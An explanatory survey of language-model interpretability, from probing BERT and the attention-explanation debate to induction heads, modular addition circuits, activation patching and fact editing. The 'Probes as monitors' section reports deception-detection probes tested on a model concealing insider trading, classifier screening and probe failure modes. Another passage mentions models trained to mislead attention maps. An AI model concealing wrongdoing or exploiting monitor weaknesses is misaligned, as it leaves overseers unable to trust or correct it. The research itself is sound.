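Computational linguists had long described sentences by their parts of speech, grammatical relations and links between pronouns and nouns, and had large collections of text that people had labelled with them. They could therefore test which known properties of language a neural language model represents, and in which layers. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace focused studies of this kind back to 2016, and think that safety researchers later rediscovered many of the results.

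Much of the work concerned BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so its attention heads can use the text on both sides of a word.

### Training and scoring a probe

To find out whether a layer represents nouns, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, records the layer's activations h for each word, and trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the label from h. The model's own weights stay fixed. The simplest probe is logistic regression:

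P(noun) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the activations, so training the probe means finding a direction w and a constant b. If a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 1, and the probe has learned weights 0.6 and 0.8 and the constant −2, the total is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 − 2 = 0.6, and the probability that the word is a noun is about 65%.

The researcher then scores the probe on new sentences, but the score means little without a comparison. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) correctly predicted 89% of part-of-speech tags from BERT's embeddings alone, before any layer had added context. A score of 90% at a higher layer would therefore be little improvement. A powerful probe may also learn the task from the labels instead of finding the answer in the model, so later researchers also tested probes on random labels. John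 Hewitt points out in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that a probe shows only whether a model encodes something in a form that probe can extract.

### One neuron for sentiment

Probes sometimes identified single neurons. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews, solely to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. A recurrent network reads text in order and keeps a running summary, which in this case consisted of 4,096 numbers. The researchers trained a probe on this summary to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that favoured using few of the numbers.

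A simple threshold on one unit classified 92.30% of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. The other units may also have carried sentiment, but they added little accuracy.

Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. The reviews were positive or negative accordingly, although some negative ones still contained positive sentences. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy because it shows that the unit affects the network's output. But sentiment in product reviews is a favourable case, since a single, slowly changing number helps predict much of the text.

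### Parse trees as distances

Grammar is harder to represent with a single number. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one step from "was" in the tree, although five words separate them. The word "store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four steps away in the tree, through "to", "went" and "chef".

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a model's activations contain such trees in the form of distances. Their probe is a matrix B, which converts each word's activations into a new list of numbers. The squared distance between words i and j is

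d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training chooses the B that minimises the following sum over all sentences, where n is the number of words in a sentence:

Σ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ |steps(i, j) − d(i, j)²|

Squared distances suit trees because each step can go in a new perpendicular direction. If "was" is at (0, 0, 0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "went" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 1, 0) and "store" at (1, 1, 1, 1), then the squared distance from "was" to "store" is 4, the number of steps between them.

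For a new sentence, the researchers linked all the words into the tree with the smallest total distance, and counted how many of its links matched those in the human-labelled tree. They compared BERT and ELMo, a recurrent model from 2018, with several baselines.

| What the tree comes from | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word embeddings, without context | 26.8% |
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% |
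| An untrained recurrent network on ELMo's embeddings | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained network is the most informative baseline because it has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer and gets the same kind of probe. The 17-point gap between them therefore comes from what ELMo learned in training. The trees also occupy few dimensions, since increasing the output of B beyond 64 or 128, out of 1,024 in BERT-large, brought no further improvement.

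However, the score of 82.5% doesn't measure how much grammar BERT contains. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) trained an ordinary parser, as small as the structural probe, on the same activations. The parser recovered more links than the probe in seven of nine languages, and beat it by 11.1 points in English. Hewitt and Manning had expected more powerful probes to score higher. They were testing the stricter claim that the distances between all pairs of words match the tree, and the comparison with the baselines is good evidence for that claim.

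### The order of BERT's layers

Tenney and colleagues asked where in BERT different kinds of linguistic information are. They trained probes for eight tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), and gave each probe a weighted average of all the layers. The probe learned the weights s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, which add up to 1, and their centre of gravity indicates where the useful information lies:

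centre = 0 × s₀ + 1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + …

Because a probe may rely on a late layer even if an earlier one would do, they also trained a series of probes that could use only the layers up to a certain point, and measured how much each additional layer improved the score. If accuracy goes from 80% at layer 0 to 90%, 94% and 95% at the next three layers, the average layer, weighted by improvement, is (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 1.4.

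Both measures put parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and then coreference. The paper's title refers to older language software, which processed text in much the same sequence. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch version of BERT, with the information for each task spread over several layers.

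The order holds only on average, and the two measures point to quite different layers. In the 24-layer model, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that shallow cues are enough to resolve the easy cases early. Some semantic tasks had no clear location. The order could also reverse in individual sentences. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a place, and changed this to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing that was "smoked".

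### What attention heads attend to

Attention seemed to offer a view into the model without any probe. For each word i, a head computes a query qᵢ, and for each word j a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The attention weights and the head's output are

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

The weights for each word add up to 1. If the products qᵢ·kⱼ for three words are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. An attention map is a picture of these weights, usually with darker lines for larger ones.

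Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined all 144 attention heads of BERT-base. They treated each head as a classifier that picks the word with the largest attention weight. For each grammatical relation, they compared the best head with the best fixed rule, such as always choosing the next word.

| Relation to find | Best head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
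| From "the" or "a" to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| From a direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| From a subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| From the first noun of a compound to the main noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some attention heads clearly specialise without being trained to. But no single head follows grammar as a whole, and for compound nouns the best head does no better than always picking the next word. Another head links expressions to earlier mentions of the same thing with 65% accuracy, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system.

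In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention fell on the marker that separates passages of text. Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to this marker when its function doesn't apply. The head for direct objects, for instance, mostly attended to the marker from words that weren't nouns. Gradients supported this explanation, since changing the attention to the marker hardly affected BERT's output. A large attention weight can therefore have little effect on what the model outputs.

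### Is attention an explanation?

By 2019, many researchers were presenting attention maps as explanations of a model's decisions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Such a network turns each word t into a list of numbers hₜ, averages these lists using the attention weights αₜ, and bases its prediction on the average.

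If attention weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace found that the rank correlation between attention and gradients was only about 0.37 on film reviews and around 0.1 on newsgroup messages about baseball and hockey. They also shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the network gave the same 1% probability that the review was positive.

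This can happen because a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into every hₜ, so different words can contribute similar amounts to the score. If two words would contribute 2.0 and 2.1, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 2.01, and swapping them gives 2.09. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention agreed much better with gradients, with correlations of about 0.65 on both datasets. In one recurrent network, which recognised diabetes from a patient's hospital notes, shuffling the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

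Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, although the network computes them with parts that it trained together with everything else. Nobody had shown that a real network would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They proposed four tests:

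- Make all the weights equal. On two news datasets this hardly reduced accuracy, so attention wasn't needed there and the datasets couldn't settle the question.
- Retrain the network from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It varied little on short film reviews and a lot on patients without diabetes.
- Give the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context, and see whether they help.
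- Train a complete second network to make the same predictions with different attention.

The fourth test partly succeeded. On IMDb reviews, a second network matched the original's performance with very different attention weights, but on most datasets the alternative weights had to stay closer to the original ones than Jain and Wallace's did. The two sets of weights then scored differently on the third test. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

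| Weights given to the simpler network | IMDb reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| The original network's attention | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| The second network's attention | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original attention appears to contain information about which words matter. On a fourth dataset, about anaemia, the alternative weights were just as useful, but they also differed less from the originals there. These results don't show that the original network made its prediction because of the highlighted words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter warned against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation".

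The two sides ended up agreeing more than their papers' titles suggest. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people and faithful if it matches what the network computes. Attention maps are often plausible without being faithful. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) added that a developer who wants to know which input words mattered should use attribution methods, because these follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention describes a single step, after information from different words has already mixed. Bastings and Filippova also cited work that trained models to put little attention on words they demonstrably relied on, which gives auditors a good reason not to trust the maps.

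In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions and argued that the answer depends heavily on the task. For example, making all the weights equal harms translation much more than text classification. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes the lasting result as a change of method, from looking at attention to intervening on the heads.

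### How many heads a model needs

Two groups had already removed attention heads in 2019. One of them, Elena Voita and colleagues, studied an English-to-Russian translation model with 48 heads in the part that processes the English. They trained it further with a penalty for each head left on. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, by only 0.15 points. Heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or following a grammatical relation, tended to be removed last.

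Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig removed attention heads from trained models without retraining them. In one translation model, removing a single head made a significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and in half of those cases the translations improved. But they could remove only about 20% of that model's heads together, and about 40% of BERT's, before performance clearly suffered. Many heads are therefore dispensable one at a time because others can perform the same function. A head with an obvious attention pattern may make no difference to performance, and removing it alone may not show whether its function matters.

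### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Probes have the same weakness as attention maps, so a probe for race couldn't show whether the mortgage model uses race. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged that finding a pattern with a probe "does not tell us how it is used".

Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with amnesic probing, which removes the information and observes what the model does without it. They trained a linear probe for a property and subtracted the probe's direction from the activations. For a direction w of length 1, this is

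h′ = h − (w·h)w

If the activations h are (3, 1) and the direction w is (0.6, 0.8), then w·h is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6w from h gives new activations of (1.44, −1.08), which have no component along w. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so they repeated the procedure until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the resulting activations.

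A probe's accuracy at detecting a property was a poor guide to how much BERT relied on that property. BERT could identify a visible word from its last layer with 94% accuracy, but with only about 62% after part-of-speech information was removed. Removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy only to about 90%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information. A probe could also find where phrases began with about 85% accuracy, yet removing this information left BERT's accuracy unchanged.

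Amnesic probing removes only what a linear probe can find, and it can't remove a property that occupies many directions without damaging much else. It shows that the information matters for a particular output, but not how the model uses it.

### Probes as monitors

Linear probes became popular again in 2025 and 2026 as a way to monitor models in use, largely because they need little computation. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B uses about 70 billion weights to process each token, and a linear probe on one of its layers adds 8,192. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested probes for detecting deception in this model. They trained the probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers, then tested them on harder cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to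 99% of the deceptive responses.

The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence. Even if the rates held in use, a million conversations containing ten deceptive ones would produce about 10,000 false alarms. A probe is therefore more useful as a first filter. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic for attempts to get dangerous information and pass suspicious exchanges to more compute-intensive ones. The system combines linear probes with separate classifier models. It needed 40 times less computation than a single classifier that processed every exchange in full, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic.

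For this purpose, it matters less whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. The signal only has to track the behaviour, but it may fail to do so on inputs that differ from the probe's training examples. Google DeepMind, which uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models, reported in 2026 that existing probe designs often failed when inputs changed from short to long, and it had to develop new designs.

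## Reverse-engineering transformers: induction heads and modular addition, 2021 to 2023

Probes and attention maps showed what a language model represents and where its heads attend, but not how it computes the next token from a text. In 2021, several of the researchers who had studied circuits in InceptionV1, and had since moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, took up that problem. That December, Elhage and colleagues explained that they did so because language models were coming into wide use and people kept discovering abilities in them, some of them harmful, even years after training. Nobody had yet attempted to reverse-engineer a language model as thoroughly as the circuits team had with InceptionV1.

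The team still thought of a network as a compiled program whose source code people could recover, but they could interpret few of the neurons in language models, so they could no longer start there. Elhage and colleagues instead studied small models with one or two layers of attention heads. They left out the MLP layers, which contain the neurons and about two thirds of a normal transformer's weights, and called their poor understanding of these layers a major weakness of the work.

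### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head gets its queries, keys and values by multiplying the residual stream by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. A fourth matrix, W_O, turns the result into something the head can add back to the stream. If xⱼ is the stream at token j, the head does two things:

score of token j, seen from token i = xᵢᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) xⱼ

output at token i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (W_OW_V) xⱼ

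The αᵢⱼ are the attention weights computed from these scores. The four matrices appear only as two products. The first, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. The second, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from those positions. Once the attention weights are fixed, the output is a weighted sum.

In a model with a single attention layer, this makes it possible to write the whole computation as a few tables. Let W_E be the matrix that turns a token t into its embedding, and W_U the one that turns the final stream into a score for every possible next token. Then

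scores at token i = W_UW_E tᵢ + Σ over heads Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (W_UW_OW_VW_E) tⱼ

The first term depends only on the current token. The second adds what each head copies from the current and earlier tokens. A head can link three tokens this way, such as "keep", "in" and "mind", even if other words come between the first two.

The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head that has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is because its QK circuit relates "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV circuit relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither circuit involves all three tokens at once. The tables are too large to read in full. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare this to understanding a large database, since it is clear how the model works but nobody can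 hold all its contents in their head.

### An induction head, token by token

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues found pairs of heads in their two-layer models that continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They named the second head in each pair an induction head.

Suppose the text so far is "Dursleys and Durs", and the model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". The next token should be "leys".

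| Position | Token | What the first head copies there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | nothing |
| 2 | urs | D |
| 3 | leys | urs |
| 4 | and | leys |
| 5 | D | and |
| 6 | urs | D |

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token into the stream. Position 3 now holds both "leys" and the information that "urs" came before it.
2. In layer 2, the induction head at position 6 forms its query from the current token, "urs".
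3. It forms its keys from what the first head copied, not from the tokens themselves. Only position 3 matches. If a match scores 5 and everything else 0, position 3 gets about 97% of the attention.
4. The OV circuit copies the token at position 3 and so raises the score for "leys".

A single ordinary layer can't do this. It computes each key from a single token, so nothing at position 3 would show that "leys" had followed "urs". It could learn from the training data that "leys" often goes with "urs", but that wouldn't help with an unfamiliar name. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the previous-token head has to be in an earlier layer than the head that uses its result.

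In the hardest test, a repeated sequence of random tokens, statistics about English could not help, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. According to a later correction, a software bug had left some connections out of one diagram, and two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to several recent tokens. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that some researchers now want a mechanistic explanation to cover the whole path from input to output. Induction heads are only one part of that path. Others soon described larger circuits, such as the one GPT-2 uses to pick the right name as the indirect object of a sentence.

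### The logit lens

The additive stream had already suggested a simpler tool. In 2020, a pseudonymous member of the online forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist, proposed the logit lens ("logit" is the usual word for a token's score). It applies the model's final step too early:

lens scores after layer n = W_U × (stream after layer n)

The lens gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer n. For example, a sentence might begin "A report about the Impressionists", with the embedding of the last word contributing 1 to the score for "have" and 0 to the score for "has". If an early layer adds 0.5 to "has" and a later one adds 2, the lens shows "have" ahead by 1 to 0.5 after the early layer and "has" ahead by 2.5 to 1 after the later one.

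The lens takes little compute and shows roughly when a prediction forms, but the stream also holds information that isn't a prediction. At position 3 in the table, for example, the first head stores the fact that "urs" came before. The induction head can't work without this information, but it may have no visible effect on the lens scores there. Elhage and colleagues preferred to trace each head's contribution instead of reading the running total. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite several critics who consider the lens a largely incomplete causal explanation. A later version, the tuned lens, learns a separate adjustment for each layer.

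### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use the text in its context without any change to its weights. The term usually means few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains a few examples of a task and the model does the next one. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used a broader definition that didn't depend on a choice of tasks. They defined it as how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, and measured it as the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th, where the loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

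They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion weights, at many points in training, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly. The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 by roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to leave a bump in the overall training curve. Ordinary one-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

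After the transition, a model reading the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* was much better at predicting "leys" when "The Dursleys" came up again. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", which is the kind of mistake an induction head should make.

Olsson and colleagues then argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They rated their own six lines of evidence for this claim.

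| Evidence that induction heads do most of the work | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They form when in-context learning improves | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the design shifts both together | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing them reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
| Some also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausible |
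| The known mechanism should help prediction | Weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | By analogy |

For the second row, they altered the attention layers so that each key could mix in the key of the token before it. With this change, a single layer can form an induction head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The result is good evidence because the team had predicted it from the mechanism.

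The evidence for the fourth row comes from a few heads in the largest model. One continued repeated sequences of random tokens, as induction heads do, but also attended to the corresponding words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

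The claim was always tentative for large models, because the team had no ablations for them and only about 15 snapshots from each training run. The team also pointed out that the transition might be when a model learns to combine layers at all, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. The score itself should also have raised doubts, because after the transition it was about 0.4 for both a tiny two-layer model and the one with 13 billion weights, although large models are far better at few-shot learning.

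### Function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared two explanations of in-context learning, induction heads and function vectors, in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. Two groups had found in 2023 that some heads produce a function vector, which is a compact representation of the task. To test a head, a researcher might average its output over many prompts that list words and their opposites, then insert the average into a prompt whose answers are in the wrong order. If the model becomes more likely to give the correct opposite, the head carries information about the task.

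Induction heads and function-vector heads are easy to confuse. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap, but function-vector heads still tended to score higher on induction than about 90% of all heads, and vice versa. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell, as others had reported. But when they spared the ones that were also strong function-vector heads, removing the rest lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did in models with more than a billion weights. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size.

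On Olsson's measure, by contrast, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt's finding therefore contradicts the popular reading of Olsson's paper more than the paper itself, which clearly stated which kind of in-context learning it measured. But it means induction heads are not the main direct cause of few-shot learning in larger models.

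They may still be a step towards it. In a set of models trained for 143,000 steps, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one, but they haven't tested what happens if a model can't form induction heads.

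### Adding numbers on a circle

The most complete reverse-engineering of the period addressed a much smaller problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, this time with an MLP layer of 512 neurons, to add two numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly learned to add the other pairs too. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking.

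The network had learned to use trigonometry. It places each number on several circles, which differ in how far round one step goes. For a circle with frequency k, the angle per step is w = 2πk/113, and the calculation is:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the position of the sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
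3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. They add up the results for all the circles, and the highest total wins.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only for the correct c, but with a single frequency some wrong answers score almost as high. For 60 + 70 with k = 14, the correct answer 17 scores 1 and the wrong answer 9 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding their cosines with equal weight gives 17 a score of 5 and 9 a score of about 1.4.

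Several independent checks support this account. A weighted sum of the cosines in step 3 explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation, and replacing all 433 with their formulas increased the loss by 3%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in the MLP layer that the output weights use, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing. When they kept only the five frequencies in the final scores, the loss fell by 70%, so the parts of the scores that their account leaves out had slightly harmed the network's performance.

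Knowing the algorithm also let them see what happened before the jump. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the trigonometric circuit, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Training steadily pushed the weights towards small values, and in the last phase this removed the memorised answers, which had been hiding the circuit's effect. The sudden jump in ability was therefore the result of gradual changes. However, the two measures require knowing the final algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

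### The same task, a different algorithm

A similar network may add in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues distinguished Nanda's algorithm, which they called the clock, from one they called the pizza. As *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains, both place the numbers on circles, so the embeddings alone don't reveal which one a network uses. The clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying parts of the embeddings. The pizza simply adds the two points:

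(cos wa, sin wa) + (cos wb, sin wb)

On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 8 + 10 all give 6. Adding the two points as arrows from the centre gives an arrow that points halfway between them, towards 3 in the first two cases and towards 9 in the third. The answer 6 therefore corresponds to the line from 3 to 9, and every other answer has its own line, like the cuts in a pizza. But arrows to opposite points cancel, so for 12 + 6 a network would have to rely on a circle with a different frequency.

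According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Zhong and colleagues showed that training settings can lead a network to learn one mechanism or the other. This doesn't undermine Nanda's account of his own network, but it weakens the hope that understanding one network means understanding others trained on the same task. The 2025 paper looks for what these networks have in common at a more abstract level.

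Networks that multiply seemed even less orderly, because researchers found that they used nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply 2 by 6 by writing them as 3² and 3³ and adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, a few frequencies are enough to describe the network, which multiplies by adding the exponents.

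A full language model also appears to contain a compact addition circuit. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, uses the same 28 neurons in one MLP layer for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

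## Testing a mechanism by intervening on it

Nanda's account of modular addition is convincing largely because removing the directions it identified destroyed the network's ability to add. Many researchers now require every account of a mechanism to predict correctly how changing the mechanism will change the network's behaviour. By that standard, a probe or an attention map can suggest a mechanism but can't establish one.

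The oldest intervention is ablation, which usually means setting an activation to zero, but this value is arbitrary. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that later parts of a network may rely on a component's average activation, so zeroing the component can cause damage unrelated to the task. Replacing the activation with its average avoids some of this damage. Activation patching instead inserts the activation from a run on another input, which is a value the network actually produces.

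### From drug trials to attention heads

Activation patching came to language models from the study of cause and effect in medicine. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Causal mediation analysis, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised in 2001, separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from its indirect effect through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to gender bias, treating a change of prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin.

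In their example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. For "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. They measured a neuron's indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the prompt, giving the neuron the activation it has for "man", and recording how much the ratio changed. They measured the direct effect by changing "nurse" to "man" while holding the neuron at its value for "nurse". In a related test of whom a pronoun refers to, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as intervening on all of them.

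In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) swapped activations between two inputs to BERT, a method they called an interchange intervention. They suspected that certain activations encode which of two words is more general, as "trees" is more general than "elms". If so, swapping in the activation from a pair with the same relation should leave BERT's answer unchanged, and swapping in one from a pair with the opposite relation should reverse it.

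In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general method. They used an existing theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated one. Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y at some location L and then adds z. The test is to run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activations at L with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it gives the predicted answer for every such pair of inputs, L holds x + y and the network uses it, which a probe alone couldn't show.

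They then studied a BERT model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with 88% accuracy on difficult sentences full of negations and words like "every". For each step of a hypothesised procedure, they tried swaps on all million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap worked as predicted. These groups were much larger for BERT than for a recurrent network with 46% accuracy. For one of the steps, probes detected the relevant information in almost every place tested, but swaps worked in only a few. BERT matched the hypothesised procedure only partially, and choosing the examples on which a hypothesis holds makes the hypothesis look better than it is.

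### How much a patch restores

Researchers usually report a patch's effect as a share of the difference between two runs. Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt has Mary giving the drink, so that "John" becomes the right answer. The measure is the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. Putting one head's clean activation into the corrupted run raises it to 2.5. Then

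share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 75%

The result depends on the measure. If these were the only two possible answers, the probability of "Mary" would be 98% in the clean run, 12% in the corrupted run and 92% after the patch. By that measure, the same patch restores 93% of the probability lost in the corrupted run.

The direction of the patch also affects what the experiment shows. Inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run shows whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run shows whether the behaviour depends on the activation it replaced. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, each will look sufficient in the first experiment and irrelevant in the second.

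### Tracing facts and rewriting them

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to ask where a model stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model's answer wrong.
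3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activation at one token and one layer.

On average across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, gave to the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

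They tested this by rewriting facts. They treated the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value v when given a key k. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, finds the key k* for a subject and a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix to

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

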